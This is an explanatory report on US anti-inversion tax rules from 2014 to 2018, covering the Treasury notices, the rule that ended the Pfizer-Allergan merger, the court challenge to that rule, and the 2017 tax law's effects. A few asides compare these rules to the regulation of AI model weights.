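An inversion put a foreign parent above the US company, and the US company's foreign subsidiary could lend to that parent instead of to the US company. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2014) explained that these "hopscotch" loans fell outside section 956 because the borrower was not American. The parent could use the money to pay its shareholders.

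In the earlier example, a US company that brought home $100 million of Irish profit owed $22.5 million of US tax on top of the Irish tax. With a hopscotch loan, the Irish subsidiary could lend the $87.5 million left after Irish tax to the new parent, and the group would not owe the $22.5 million. The notice treats such a loan as an investment in the United States if the subsidiary makes it within ten years after the inversion. The US company then owes the tax as though it had received the money itself.

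The government also blocked a more elaborate method called "de-controlling". The new parent would buy, say, 60 percent of the foreign subsidiary's stock, leaving the US company with 40 percent. The subsidiary would no longer be under US control for tax purposes, so section 956 would stop applying to it. The notice treats the new parent as having invested in the US company, and the US company as having passed the money down to the subsidiary, so US control continues for tax purposes.

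The rules on hopscotch loans and de-controlling applied only where the old shareholders held at least 60 percent of the new parent. The notice did not restrict earnings stripping, which Treasury officials in 2002 had considered the main attraction of inverting. The IRS asked for comments on how to address it and deferred any rules.

### What the companies did next

AbbVie cancelled its purchase of Shire. Medtronic went ahead with Covidien but changed its financing so that it no longer relied on foreign earnings. This change is consistent with the rule on hopscotch loans, which had made those earnings more expensive to use. Burger King completed its merger on December 12, 2014.

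The drug maker Salix and the fruit company Chiquita also dropped their merger plans. Salix gave the tougher rules as a reason for ending its $2.7 billion merger with Italy's Cosmo, according to a press report that Flynt cites. These decisions are reasonable evidence that the notice mattered, since they came within weeks of it. Marples and Gravelle point out that nobody can know how many unannounced deals it prevented.

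The different outcomes make sense because the notice did not prohibit mergers. A group that met the 80 percent limit without cash boxes or special dividends kept its foreign parent and could still use earnings stripping. But it lost cheap access to old foreign profits, which mattered more to some companies than to others.

### The 2015 notice

Companies kept proposing deals, and on November 19, 2015, the IRS published *Additional Rules Regarding Inversions and Related Transactions* (Notice 2015-79). The notice changed the ownership calculation again and closed a gap in the activity test.

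Some companies had merged with a firm in one foreign country and put the new parent in another. A US company might combine with a German one under an Irish parent because Ireland taxed the group more lightly or had a better tax treaty with the United States. Congress had respected deals below the 80 percent threshold because they might have a real business purpose, but Treasury officials thought such a purpose much less likely when the new parent was in neither company's home country.

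The notice therefore removes the foreign partner's stock from the denominator in such cases. If the US company's shareholders receive 65 shares of the Irish parent and the German company's shareholders receive 35, the ownership percentage rises from 65 to 100, because the calculation becomes 65 out of 65. Moving the German company to Ireland just before the merger doesn't avoid the rule, because the IRS looks at where the company was resident before any step in the plan. The rule makes no exception for companies that chose the third country for reasons other than tax, but it applies only if the ownership percentage would otherwise be between 60 and 80.

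The notice also addressed companies that enlarged the foreign side with business assets rather than cash. The existing regulations excluded stock issued for any property that a company acquired mainly to avoid section 7874. Some taxpayers read this as covering only disguised transfers of cash or securities, but the notice clarified that it covers any property. In the IRS's example, an unrelated foreign partnership puts real business assets into a new foreign parent for 25 shares, and the US company's shareholders receive the other 75. If avoiding the law was a principal purpose of acquiring the assets, the 25 shares do not count, and the US shareholders' percentage rises from 75 to 100. The rule has no numerical threshold that a company can stay under, but the IRS may have to dispute the company's motives to apply it.

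The activity test had a gap because section 7874 applies it to the country where the parent is chartered, even if the parent is tax resident elsewhere. Suppose a group with 30 percent of its business in Mexico charters its parent there and manages it from Bermuda. The group passes the US test, but Mexico does not tax the parent as a resident because it ignores where a company is chartered, so the group has used its Mexican business to obtain a tax home in Bermuda. Under the 2015 notice, a group can pass the test only if the country where it has its business also taxes the parent as a resident.

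Other changes made it harder to move assets out after an inversion. The IRS was concerned about foreign subsidiaries that owned valuable technology they had developed but not yet brought to market. The technology had produced no profits, so a tax based on past profits would miss most of its value when the group moved the subsidiary out from under the US company. The notice instead taxes the full gain in the subsidiary's stock. Unreleased model weights could be such property, since a developer may have spent heavily on them before earning anything.

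Marples and Gravelle judge that the 2015 changes had less effect on inversions than the 2014 changes. Many deals did not use a third country, and the rule on added assets mostly clarified an existing rule.

### Why the Treasury wanted legislation

The statute limited the ownership percentage, companies changed the values used to calculate it, and the Treasury used both notices to change the calculation and reverse the effect. Companies then looked for loopholes in the new wording. The 2014 rule on de-controlling, for instance, exempted transactions that reduced the US company's stake in the foreign subsidiary by no more than 10 percent. The IRS found that some taxpayers were measuring the stake in dollars. If a foreign parent puts $25 million into a subsidiary worth $100 million, the US company's share falls from 100 percent to 80 percent, but its stock is still worth $100 million, so under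 this reading its stake has not decreased. The 2015 notice specified that the reduction must be measured in percentage of ownership.

The activity test led to fewer adjustments of this kind once the Treasury had set it at 25 percent. A dividend or a well-chosen partner may be enough to change the relative value of two merging companies, but moving a quarter of a group's employees is a much larger undertaking. The problem the IRS found in 2015 concerned the parent's residence, not inflated payroll or assets.

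In September 2014 Lew called legislation "the only way to close the door on these transactions entirely" in *Remarks by Treasury Secretary Jacob J. Lew on a Press Conference Call*. In November 2015 he credited the first notice with slowing the pace of inversions, as ThinkAdvisor's *IRS, Treasury Continue Tax Inversion Crackdown* (2015) reported, but he still said that "only legislation can decisively stop inversions", as Fox Business' *Treasury Unveils New Steps Aimed At Curbing Inversions* (2015) quoted him.

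The Treasury could decide which shares counted, but the thresholds of 60 and 80 percent were in the statute. The Congressional Research Service noted that section 7874 also lets the Treasury make "adjustments" to how the section applies, and suggested that this might include changing the thresholds. No court had ruled on the question, and the IRS had not publicly said how it read the word. Several bills in Congress would have treated the parent as domestic if the old shareholders held at least half of it. They would also have made 25 percent the minimum for the activity test, so that a later administration could not lower it. None became law.

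Companies could therefore avoid most of the new rules by choosing a larger foreign partner. Marples and Gravelle report that companies structured some deals after the 2014 notice to keep the ownership percentage below 60. In May 2016 the American oil services firm FMC Technologies and France's Technip announced a merger under a new British parent. This was a third-country deal of the kind the 2015 notice described, but each side would own about half, so the notice did not affect it. Four days after the 2015 notice, Pfizer announced the largest of the deals below 60 percent, a merger with the Irish company Allergan that would leave Pfizer's shareholders with 56 percent.

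## Pfizer, Allergan and the 2016 rule on serial acquisitions

Allergan was large enough to keep Pfizer's shareholders below 60 percent because it had grown by combining with American companies. Its Irish parent was created in 2013, when the US drug company Actavis merged with the Irish company Warner Chilcott. Marples and Gravelle report that Actavis's shareholders received 77 percent of the new parent, below the 80 percent that would have made it count as American. On those figures, Warner Chilcott was worth about 30 percent as much as Actavis.

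The Irish company kept the name Actavis and bought US companies, paying partly in its own stock. In 2014 it merged with Forest Laboratories, which was expected to save about $100 million a year in tax. In 2015 it bought Allergan, the maker of Botox, and took its name. The old Allergan's shareholders owned a minority of the combined company, so the deal was not an inversion under section 7874. Each purchase made the Irish parent more valuable, so it could merge with a larger US company the next time.

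### The merger agreement

Pfizer tried to move its legal home to Britain in 2014 by buying AstraZeneca, but the bid failed. On November 23, 2015, it announced a merger with Allergan worth about $160 billion. According to the companies' press release, reprinted in Pharmacy Times' *Pfizer and Allergan to Merge* (2015), Allergan would become the parent company, keep its Irish legal domicile and change its name to Pfizer plc. Pfizer's shareholders would own about 56 percent of it, assuming they took $12 billion in cash instead of stock, the most the agreement allowed.

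Pfizer would have had more control over the group than its shareholders' 56 percent stake implied. All 11 of its directors would have sat on the 15-member board, its chief executive, Ian Read, would have run the company, and the operational headquarters would have been in New York. Under a test based on management, the group might well have counted as American, although the plan put the "principal executive offices" in Ireland.

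The Treasury's earlier rules did not affect the deal. The 2014 limits on loans from foreign subsidiaries applied only if the US company's former shareholders owned at least 60 percent of the combined company, and the 2015 rule on third countries did not apply because Allergan was already Irish. Fortune (2015) explained that Pfizer had avoided the rules by agreeing to pay a high price for Allergan, which gave Allergan's shareholders a larger stake.

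Estimates of the tax at stake varied widely. Americans for Tax Fairness, an advocacy group that favors higher taxes on large companies, said Pfizer would avoid a $35 billion tax bill. Pfizer expected to save $1.2 billion in the following year. Fortune (2016) criticized the larger figure for including tax that Pfizer would probably never have owed, since it could leave its foreign profits abroad. But the merger could have been valuable to Pfizer if it made those profits available to shareholders without the US tax.

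### The rule of April 4, 2016

The Treasury and the IRS published regulations on April 4, 2016. Most of them formalized the 2014 and 2015 notices, but several were new. Of these, the rule on serial acquisitions mattered most to Pfizer. The IRS's *Inversions and Related Transactions* (2016) calls it the "multiple domestic entity acquisition rule". When a foreign company acquires a US company, the rule excludes from the ownership calculation any stock the foreign company issued to acquire other US companies in the previous three years.

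A simplified example shows the problem the rule addressed. An Irish company worth $70 million buys US company A, worth $100 million, with newly issued shares. A's shareholders receive 58.8 percent of the combined company, so section 7874 does not apply. The Irish company is now worth $170 million, and a year later it buys US company B, worth $250 million, in the same way. B's shareholders receive 59.5 percent, so section 7874 does not apply to this deal either, even though the original Irish business makes up only a sixth of the group.

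Under a 2009 regulation, the IRS could combine the two purchases only if they were part of one plan. The 2016 rule doesn't require a plan.

| How the IRS treats the purchases of A and B | Calculation ($ million) | Ownership percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, before the 2016 rule | 250 / 420 | 59.5 |
| Separately, under the 2016 rule | 250 / 320 | 78.1 |
| As one plan | 350 / 420 | 83.3 |

The 2016 rule removes A's $100 million from the denominator but does not add it to the numerator, so it has a smaller effect than combining the deals would.

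The three-year period ends on the day the contract for the new deal becomes binding. To calculate the exclusion, the IRS counts the shares that the earlier US company's shareholders received, subtracts a proportionate part of any shares the foreign company has since bought back, and multiplies the result by the share price when the new deal closes. If the price has doubled since the earlier deal, the excluded amount doubles too. An earlier acquisition doesn't count if the US company's shareholders received less than 5 percent of the foreign company and that stock was worth no more than $50 million.

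A company could still avoid the rule by waiting more than three years between deals, or by buying US companies with cash, because a cash purchase creates no new shares to exclude.

### What the rule did to Pfizer's percentage

Suppose Pfizer's shareholders hold 56 of every 100 shares in the merged company and Allergan's hold the other 44. The percentage then depends on how many of those 44 shares the rule excludes.

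| Allergan shares excluded | Calculation | Ownership percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 / 100 | 56 |
| 6.7 | 56 / 93.3 | 60 |
| 20 | 56 / 80 | 70 |
| 30 | 56 / 70 | 80 |

Americans for Tax Fairness estimated that the rule would raise the figure to roughly 70 percent, which implies that about 20 of Allergan's 44 shares would not count. The parent would still be foreign, but the group would face the tax on inversion gain and the 2014 limits on using old foreign profits.

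According to a federal court's later order, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Court Issues Amended Opinion Invalidating Anti-Inversion Rule* (2020), the rule would have had a more severe result, making the merged company a US corporation for tax purposes. That treatment requires the US company's former shareholders to own at least 80 percent of the merged company.

Allergan's history makes the court's description plausible. The 2013 merger fell within the three-year period, and it counts as an acquisition of a US company because the new Irish parent acquired Actavis. The rule would therefore exclude the 77 percent of the parent's stock that Actavis's shareholders received, as well as the stock issued later for Forest and the old Allergan. Leaving aside Allergan's other share sales and its buybacks, which would change the result, no more than 23 percent of its shares would still count. That is about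 10 of the 44, which would put Pfizer's shareholders at 85 percent or more.

On April 6, two days after the Treasury's announcement, Pfizer (2016) said that it and Allergan had ended their merger by mutual agreement. The companies had concluded that the Treasury's action was an "Adverse Tax Law Change" under their contract, and Pfizer agreed to pay Allergan $150 million for its expenses. *Anti-Inversion Rules, the Pfizer-Allergan Merger, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's Challenge* (2017), a law review note, reports that Allergan's share price fell by 14.7 percent and that its chief executive, Brent Saunders, said he felt "blindsided".

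Marples and Gravelle report that the fertilizer company CF Industries and its Dutch partner OCI called off their pending merger, and that the crane makers Terex and Konecranes scaled theirs down. Johnson Controls went ahead with its merger with Tyco. Tyco had moved to Bermuda in 1997, so the stock it issued then was far outside the three-year period. Pacific Research Institute's *Who's Afraid of Anti-Inversion Rules?* (2016) noted that several pending inversions had survived largely unharmed and questioned how much the Treasury had achieved. A rule aimed at companies that had recently grown through US acquisitions would be expected to affect some deals more than others.

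### Back-to-back acquisitions

The April regulations also covered inversions carried out in two steps. For example, a US company with 30 percent of its business in Germany might first put itself under a German parent. The group passes the substantial business activities test, so the parent counts as foreign. Under the same plan, an Irish company then acquires the German parent. The group does little business in Ireland, so it would have failed the test if it had moved there directly.

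Companies could argue that the Irish company had bought a German company, not an American one. An existing regulation generally supported this argument, because section 7874 is not meant to apply when a company that already has a foreign parent is acquired. The new "multiple-step acquisition rule" treats the Irish purchase as another acquisition of the US company, so Irish stock that the original US shareholders receive in exchange for their German stock counts toward the ownership percentage. The rule also applies if a third foreign company then buys the Irish one.

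Unlike the rule that affected Pfizer, the multiple-step rule applies only when the acquisitions are part of a plan or a series of related transactions. It has no three-year limit, so a company that planned both steps from the start cannot avoid it by waiting.

### Earnings stripping under section 385

On the same day, the Treasury proposed rules against earnings stripping, which its 2014 notice had not restricted. It used section 385 of the tax code, which lets it decide whether a financial instrument counts as debt or stock. The distinction matters because a company can deduct interest but not dividends.

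The Treasury Department was mainly concerned about loans that brought no new money into the United States. For example, a US subsidiary could give its Irish parent a note promising to pay $100 million with 5 percent interest. The subsidiary received nothing in return, because the note was a dividend, but it could deduct $5 million of interest every year. This saved it $1.75 million in tax at the 35 percent rate. The proposed rules would treat the note as stock and end the deduction. They would also apply if the subsidiary borrowed cash from a related company and paid it out as a dividend.

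The proposal exempted loans that paid for real investment, such as a new factory, and generally applied only to groups with more than $50 million of internal debt. It covered foreign-owned groups whether or not they had inverted, as Olson had recommended in 2002. The Economic Policy Institute's *Treasury acts to curb inversions* supported the rules but expected companies to find ways around the investment exemption, because a subsidiary that borrows from its parent to build a factory can spend its own cash on something else.

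The proposal also let the IRS divide a single loan into part debt and part stock when it audited a company. It required large groups to keep documents showing that their internal loans were real, including evidence that the borrower could be expected to repay.

The Treasury narrowed the rules after public comments. The final version of October 2016 dropped the power to divide a loan and exempted debt issued by foreign companies, along with short-term loans, shared cash pools and regulated financial companies. In July 2017, under the Trump administration, the Treasury put the rules on a list of eight for review and delayed the documentation requirement by a year. Some of the limits on debt that financed no new investment were temporary and expired in October 2019, but the same administration issued final versions in May 2020.

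### The Chamber of Commerce's lawsuit

In August 2016 the Texas Association of Business and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, sued the IRS and the Treasury in federal court in Texas. They challenged only the rule on serial acquisitions. They argued that the Treasury had no authority to make it, that it was arbitrary, and that the Treasury had skipped the public comment period required by the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules.

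The government replied that the groups had no standing, meaning they had not shown an injury a court could remedy. Judge Lee Yeakel disagreed because Allergan, a member of the Chamber, had lost a specific deal because of the rule and said it would pursue other inversions if the court struck the rule down. He did not require Allergan to negotiate another merger first, since the rule would have made the talks pointless. He also accepted evidence that the Treasury had used Allergan's acquisitions to design the rule.

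The government also relied on the Anti-Injunction Act, which bars lawsuits that would stop the IRS from assessing or collecting a tax. Companies normally can't challenge a rule until the IRS applies it to them. Yeakel held that the act didn't bar this suit, because the rule determined who was subject to a tax, a step that comes before assessment or collection.

Yeakel ruled for the government on whether the Treasury had the authority to issue the rule. Section 7874 lets the Treasury write regulations to "treat stock as not stock" and to prevent companies from avoiding the section's purposes, and he concluded that disregarding Allergan's stock was within these powers. He also found that the rule was not arbitrary, because the Treasury had explained in detail how a company could use a series of acquisitions to get below the thresholds.

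But the government lost on procedure. The Treasury had issued the rule in two forms, as a proposal open to comment and as a temporary regulation that took effect immediately. The government argued that the tax code allowed temporary regulations without prior comment. Yeakel disagreed, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires any exception to its comment requirement to be express, and he found no express exception in the tax code.

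The lawyers also argued that the rule merely interpreted the statute, which would have made a comment period unnecessary. Yeakel pointed out that the power to treat stock as if it were not stock let the Treasury change how the statute works, so the wording that had supported its claim of authority undercut its procedural defense. He struck down the temporary rule on September 29, 2017, and issued an amended order with the same result a week later.

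EY's *District Court holds Treasury Department violated APA's notice-and-comment requirement* (2017) describes the ruling as the first to invalidate a temporary tax regulation solely for skipping the comment period. The ruling did not bind other courts. Export controls on AI model weights might not face the same challenge, because Congress has exempted most export-control rules from these comment requirements.

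### The 2018 regulations and the dropped appeal

The government appealed in November 2017. But the proposed version of the rule had been open for comment since April 2016, so the Treasury could correct the mistake without winning in court. On July 12, 2018, it issued final regulations, which Marples and Gravelle say made only minor changes to the 2016 rules. Two weeks later, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the appeals court dismissed the appeal at the government's request.

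The Chamber had won a ruling that the IRS must follow the same procedures as other agencies. That ruling stood, and the Treasury's rule on serial acquisitions also remained in place. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2018) told clients that the earlier guidance had a "fundamental impact" on the merger market, partly because it made a foreign holding company more likely to count as American.

### Whether an unlawful rule worked

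Pfizer had abandoned the merger almost 18 months before Yeakel struck down the temporary rule. The tax scholar Andy Grewal observed in *Loss in Anti-Inversion Case Strikes Potentially Major Blow on IRS's Rulemaking Authority*, published by the Yale Journal on Regulation, that the rule had already had its intended effect. The evidence for this is unusually direct, because Pfizer withdrew within two days of the Treasury's announcement and gave it as the reason.

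The Treasury may not have needed to break the law to get this result. The tax code generally allows a final regulation to apply from the date the Treasury published the proposal. If the Treasury had only proposed the rule in April 2016, Pfizer would have had to decide whether to complete a $160 billion merger that a later regulation might treat as an inversion from the start. The immediate effective date removed any doubt, but that risk alone might well have led Pfizer to withdraw.

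The merger's long timetable also helped the Treasury. The companies announced the deal in November 2015 and expected to complete it in the second half of 2016, which gave officials months to study it and write a rule. The rule applied only to acquisitions completed on or after April 4, 2016, so it could not have stopped a deal that had already closed. An AI developer that can copy its model weights to a foreign server in a few hours would not give regulators that much time.

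### Changing the rules for a pending deal

Critics objected that the Treasury had changed the law to stop a particular transaction. American Action Forum, a think tank, wrote that the rule "appeared to be tailor-made" for the merger. The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2016) noted that Pfizer and Allergan had signed their agreement in November 2015, but the rule would still have applied to them because they had not yet completed the merger. It reported that some people considered this unfair.

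The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Complaint* (2016) argued more broadly that companies could not rely on the numerical thresholds Congress had set if officials could change the calculation whenever a lawful deal displeased them, and that this uncertainty would harm investment as well as mergers. Nearly 50 bills to tighten the law had failed since 2005, and Lew had said in July 2014 that there were limits to what the Treasury could do without legislation.

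Pfizer and Allergan had some warning. The statute had allowed the Treasury to disregard stock since 2004, and the Treasury had used this power in two notices in the previous 19 months. The companies' contract also let them withdraw if tax law changed, so they had considered the possibility. But neither notice had mentioned serial acquisitions, and the 2009 regulation had suggested that separate purchases were safe unless they were part of a plan. The right to withdraw also did not protect shareholders and business partners who had made decisions on the assumption that the merger would go ahead.

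The objection is stronger against the effective date than against the rule itself. The Treasury could have exempted signed deals, which would have protected the companies' expectations but let the largest inversion in history go ahead. Congress had also backdated section 7874, to March 2003, but unlike the Treasury, it did not need to hold a comment period first.

### Deference to agencies after 2024

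When Yeakel decided the case, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. If Congress has expressly given an agency discretion, courts still respect it, but they decide how far it extends and whether the agency used it reasonably.

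The serial acquisition rule is fairly strong under this approach, because section 7874 expressly gives the Treasury power to disregard stock. Yeakel relied on the wording of that power and did not need to defer to the Treasury's interpretation of an unclear term.

The rule could still be vulnerable to a dispute over what counts as avoiding the statute. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its *Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment and Request for Oral Argument* (2016) that the Treasury could disregard only transactions designed to meet the ownership test artificially. Actavis bought real businesses, and the rule applies even if a company had no further deal in mind when it made the earlier acquisitions. Yeakel rejected the argument, but another judge could accept it.

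The 25 percent threshold in the substantial business activities test may be at greater risk. The Congressional Research Service had expected courts to uphold it under the old doctrine. A judge could now decide independently whether a group with 20 percent of its business in a country has "substantial" activities there, although the Treasury could cite its general power to write rules under section 7874.

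Companies also have more time to bring such challenges. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors*, decided in July 2024, the Supreme Court held that the six-year limit for suing over a federal regulation starts when the regulation injures the challenger, not when the agency issues it. So a company first harmed by the 2018 regulations in 2027 could still sue, if a court agreed with Yeakel that the company need not wait for a tax bill.

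## The 2017 tax law and what ended the inversion wave

In December 2017, while the government's appeal in the Chamber of Commerce case was pending, Congress changed the taxes that companies had been inverting to avoid. The new law, often called the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, cut the corporate tax rate from 35 percent to 21 percent, changed how foreign profits are taxed, and added penalties for companies that inverted. Inversions have been rare since, but most of the decline came before Congress voted.

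### A smaller gain from leaving

Marples and Gravelle write that the law replaced deferral with a tax on global intangible low-taxed income (GILTI). A US parent owed this tax every year on its subsidiaries' active foreign profits, whether or not it brought them home, but at a lower rate than on domestic profits. The law exempted a 10 percent return on tangible assets such as factories and let the company deduct half of the remaining profit, which made the rate 10.5 percent. The company could then subtract 80 percent of the foreign tax it had paid from its US bill.

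The table shows the effect on the group in the earlier example, which has $100 million of profit in the United States and $100 million in Ireland. It assumes the group has no tangible assets in Ireland.

| Arrangement | Total tax before 2018 ($ million) | Total tax under the 2017 law ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| US parent, Irish profit stays abroad | 47.5 | 34 |
| US parent, Irish profit comes home | 70 | 34 |
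| Irish parent | 47.5 | 33.5 |
| Irish parent, which also collects $20 million of interest from the US business | 43 | 31.8 |

The US tax on the Irish profit is now $0.5 million ($10.5 million minus a $10 million credit). For a group that wants to use its Irish profit at home, the saving from an Irish parent falls from $22.5 million to $0.5 million. The extra gain from earnings stripping falls from $4.5 million to $1.7 million, because each dollar of interest saves 21 cents of US tax instead of 35.

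The result is different for profit in a country with no corporate tax. A US parent could once leave $100 million in Bermuda and pay nothing on it for years. Under the 2017 law, it owed the United States $10.5 million immediately, while a foreign parent that owned the Bermudian business directly owed nothing. A US parent therefore became more expensive for a company that had never planned to bring the money home. Marples and Gravelle conclude that it is unclear whether the new system was more or less generous to firms considering an inversion, many of which owned valuable intangible assets. They add that a rate cut could not entirely remove the motive to invert unless Congress matched the lowest rate abroad, which might be zero.

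The law also gave companies a reason to keep patents and similar assets in the United States. It let them deduct 37.5 percent of the income those assets earned from foreign customers, which cut the tax rate on that income to about 13 percent. The deduction was due to shrink after 2025, which would have raised the rate to 16.4 percent.

The 2025 tax law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, prevented most of that increase. *Coming to America* (Hollender, Spinowitz and Fackler, 2026) reports that the law set the rate on this export income at 14 percent, made most of the other 2017 rate cuts permanent and let companies credit more foreign tax against the US tax on their subsidiaries' profits. None of the changes the paper lists affects the penalties on companies that invert.

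### Penalties on companies that still inverted

Those penalties apply when the old shareholders own at least 60 percent but less than 80 percent of the new parent. For a company with large profits abroad, the most expensive penalty is a higher tax on what it earned there before 2018. The 2017 law taxed these profits once, at 15.5 percent if held in cash and 8 percent if invested in other assets. A company that first inverts within ten years of December 22, 2017, owes 35 percent instead. With $10 billion of these profits in cash, its bill would rise from $1.55 billion to $3.5 billion, and it could not use foreign tax credits against the increase. An AI developer founded in the 2020s has no profits from before 2018, so this penalty would not affect it.

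The law also created a minimum tax called BEAT, aimed at companies that shift profit abroad through payments to foreign affiliates. BEAT adds certain deductible payments, such as interest, back into a company's income. It normally excludes payments to affiliates for goods the company resells, but includes them for companies that inverted after November 9, 2017. If such a company's US business buys $50 million of medicines from its Irish parent to resell, it must calculate BEAT without subtracting that $50 million. Skadden's *US Tax Reform and Cross-Border M&A* (2019) says this could make BEAT "far more onerous" for inverted companies.

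Two other penalties affect individuals. Shareholders of a newly inverted company pay ordinary income tax rates on its dividends instead of the reduced rates of up to 20 percent. The law also raised the excise tax on the stock-based pay of officers and directors to 20 percent from the 15 percent in place since 2005.

The 2017 law also addressed de-controlling, in which the new foreign parent bought enough of the US company's foreign subsidiary to free it from US control. In testing for control, the law counted the parent's stock in the subsidiary as the US company's, so the subsidiary remained under US control for tax purposes.

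A merger that leaves the old shareholders with 59 percent of the combined company avoids the 2017 law's penalties on inverters, as it would have avoided most of the Treasury's earlier rules. Skadden wrote in 2019 that the law's record against inversions was "likely to be mixed".

### The Congressional Budget Office's estimates

The Congressional Budget Office published its study of inversions in September 2017, three months before the law passed. The office compiled its list of 60 completed deals from news coverage, an academic study and companies' securities filings. It left out companies that moved abroad after a private equity takeover or a bankruptcy, because those events changed much more than the company's tax home. Including them would have raised the total to 73.

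To estimate a company's saving, the office multiplied the company's earnings in the year after the inversion by its ratio of tax expense to earnings in the year before. It then compared the result with the tax expense the company reported. For example, a company with a ratio of 29 percent before the move and earnings of $400 million afterwards would have an expected tax expense of $116 million. If it reported $72 million, or 18 percent, the estimated saving would be $44 million.

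The average saving was $45 million. This figure and the average drop from 29 percent to 18 percent are based on 26 of the 52 companies that inverted between 1994 and 2014, because the office needed complete accounts and a profit in both years. Changes in tax expense ranged from a saving of $237 million to an increase of $45 million, with increases at seven companies.

The estimate is less reliable for deals in which a US company merged with a foreign one, because the accounts after the merger include the foreign partner's profits, which another country may already have been taxing lightly. When the office counted only the US company's share of the earnings, the average saving fell by as much as $7 million. The figures also come from financial accounts, not tax returns, and they leave out the capital gains tax that shareholders paid when their company inverted.

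Companies that inverted before the 2004 law cut their ratio by an average of 15 percentage points, compared with 6 points for those that inverted later. The office thought the early deals had probably saved more because companies could then easily move to countries with no corporate tax. If so, section 7874 reduced the tax savings even from inversions it did not prevent.

Drugs, insurance and oil drilling accounted for almost 40 percent of the 60 deals. The United States taxed royalties and certain kinds of insurance and oil income in the year a foreign subsidiary earned them, so these companies gained less from deferral and more from having a foreign parent. But even among drug makers, the nine companies that had inverted by the end of 2015 held only 3 percent of the industry's assets in 2011.

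The office also projected that further inversions and profit shifting would reduce corporate tax revenue by 2.5 percent, or $12 billion, in 2027. The projection assumed the tax law of early 2017, so the rate cut that December made it out of date.

### Foreign takeovers instead of inversions

In 2014, before the Treasury issued its notice in September, ten companies announced that they were considering inversions. Together they had more assets than the 48 companies that had inverted from 1994 through 2013. Only four of the ten completed their deals.

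Pfizer, which tried to buy AstraZeneca, held 57 percent of the ten companies' assets. According to the Congressional Budget Office, that deal failed because the two sides could not agree. The notice therefore cannot explain most of the decline as measured by assets.

Of the six companies whose deals fell through, three became targets of foreign buyers. Canada's Valeant, for example, bought Salix after Salix dropped its merger with Cosmo. Section 7874 does not apply to such takeovers, though the Congressional Budget Office considered them more likely than inversions to move business activity out of the United States. A government that wants to keep control of AI model weights would have even more reason to worry about foreign takeovers, because the buyer would control the developer as well as where it is legally based.

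Companies announced at least 14 more inversions between the 2014 notice and January 2017, and completed five of these in 2015 and six in 2016. That completion rate is much higher than four out of ten, perhaps because the companies knew the new rules when they planned their deals. Seven companies completed inversions in 2015, including two that had planned them before the notice, matching the 2012 record.

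These counts show no fall in the number of deals by 2015, although several of the largest had collapsed. They conflict with a common account of the period, reported in Reuters' *Tax inversion deals saved U.S. companies $45 million on average* (2017), that the wave "largely ended in 2015 after a regulatory crackdown".

### Weighing the explanations

Marples and Gravelle report, using federal data, that acquisitions of US businesses by Irish buyers fell from $176 billion in 2015 to $35 billion in 2016 and $7 billion in 2017. Acquisitions by buyers from all countries fell by only 15 percent in 2016 and 32 percent in 2017, so something specifically discouraged deals with Irish parent companies.

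The Irish figures include ordinary takeovers, such as Actavis's purchase of Allergan in 2015, and a few very large deals can make up most of a year's total. The decline in acquisitions therefore overstates the decline in inversions, but it shows when the largest Irish deals stopped.

The rate cut came too late to have caused most of the fall. By December 2017 the annual Irish total had dropped by 96 percent from its 2015 level, and Marples and Gravelle had reported a decline in inversions in the August 2017 edition of their study. Companies waiting for a tax cut could explain part of the drop in 2017. Pfizer's chief executive indicated in the summer of 2017 that deals were generally on hold while Congress considered tax reform. But few companies would have cancelled mergers in the spring of 2016 in the hope of a tax law that passed 20 months later.

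The Treasury's rules fit the timing better, particularly for 2016. Its rule on serial acquisitions stopped Pfizer's $160 billion merger with Allergan. If the merger had gone ahead and been recorded in the statistics at near that value, the Irish total for 2016 would have been higher than in 2015. Investors also seem to have expected the rules to work. Shares in companies that were likely to invert fell when the Treasury signaled tougher rules and rose when a court ruled against the Treasury.

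The effect of publicity is harder to separate from the effect of the rules, because politicians, reporters and Treasury officials all turned their attention to inversions in the summer of 2014. The Congressional Budget Office attributed part of that year's slowdown to press scrutiny and growing public hostility. But Burger King, the best-known company in the group, completed its deal, and the number of inversions did not fall in 2015. Bad publicity probably mattered most to companies that sold to the public and stood to save only a modest amount of tax, such as Stanley Works in 2002.

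Failed negotiations ended the largest deal of 2014 but cannot explain a lasting decline, since mergers fall through every year for commercial reasons. A later example is the merger that the car parts maker Dana announced in March 2018, three months after the rate cut, with a business owned by the British company GKN. The deal would have moved Dana's headquarters from Ohio to Britain and left its shareholders with less than 60 percent of the combined company. The plan suggests that some companies still saw advantages in a foreign parent. Dana dropped it after a decision by GKN's shareholders.

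The insurer Assurant also revised a planned inversion in January 2018 so that its headquarters stayed in the United States. The timing suggests that the new law influenced the decision, but the law both lowered the tax rate and added penalties, and we cannot tell from Assurant's case which mattered more.

Academic research has not settled the question either. Andrew Lyon, writing in Tax Notes (2020), argued that the old system had made US companies takeover targets, because their foreign businesses could be worth more to a foreign owner that paid less tax on them. Marples and Gravelle report his finding that foreign acquisitions of US firms were 25 percent lower in 2018 and 2019 than in the previous two years, while US acquisitions of foreign firms rose by 50 percent, a change he attributed to the 2017 law. Later research has mostly found that US multinationals made fewer foreign acquisitions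 after the law, which casts doubt on the 50 percent figure. Inversions are also a small and unusual part of cross-border mergers, so research on those mergers in general is of limited help in explaining them.

Evidence from other countries suggests that tax rates are only part of the reason companies move. Col and co-authors collected data on 691 inversions out of 11 countries between 1996 and 2013. Lower tax rates did attract companies, but a third moved to a country where the statutory rate was no lower than at home, and only two in five chose a tax haven. Companies tended to choose nearby countries with similar standards of corporate governance. A rate cut would have had little effect on a company moving for other reasons.

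Marples and Gravelle conclude that the Treasury's rules dramatically slowed inversions and that the 2017 penalties may also have had some effect. The timing supports their account of the decline, but it is weaker evidence about why inversions did not return, because the lower tax rate, the new penalties and the final 2018 regulations have all been in force since. Mergers that left the US company's former shareholders with less than 60 percent of the combined company also became rare, even though they avoided the penalties. The rules on counting shares cannot fully explain that, but a smaller tax saving could.

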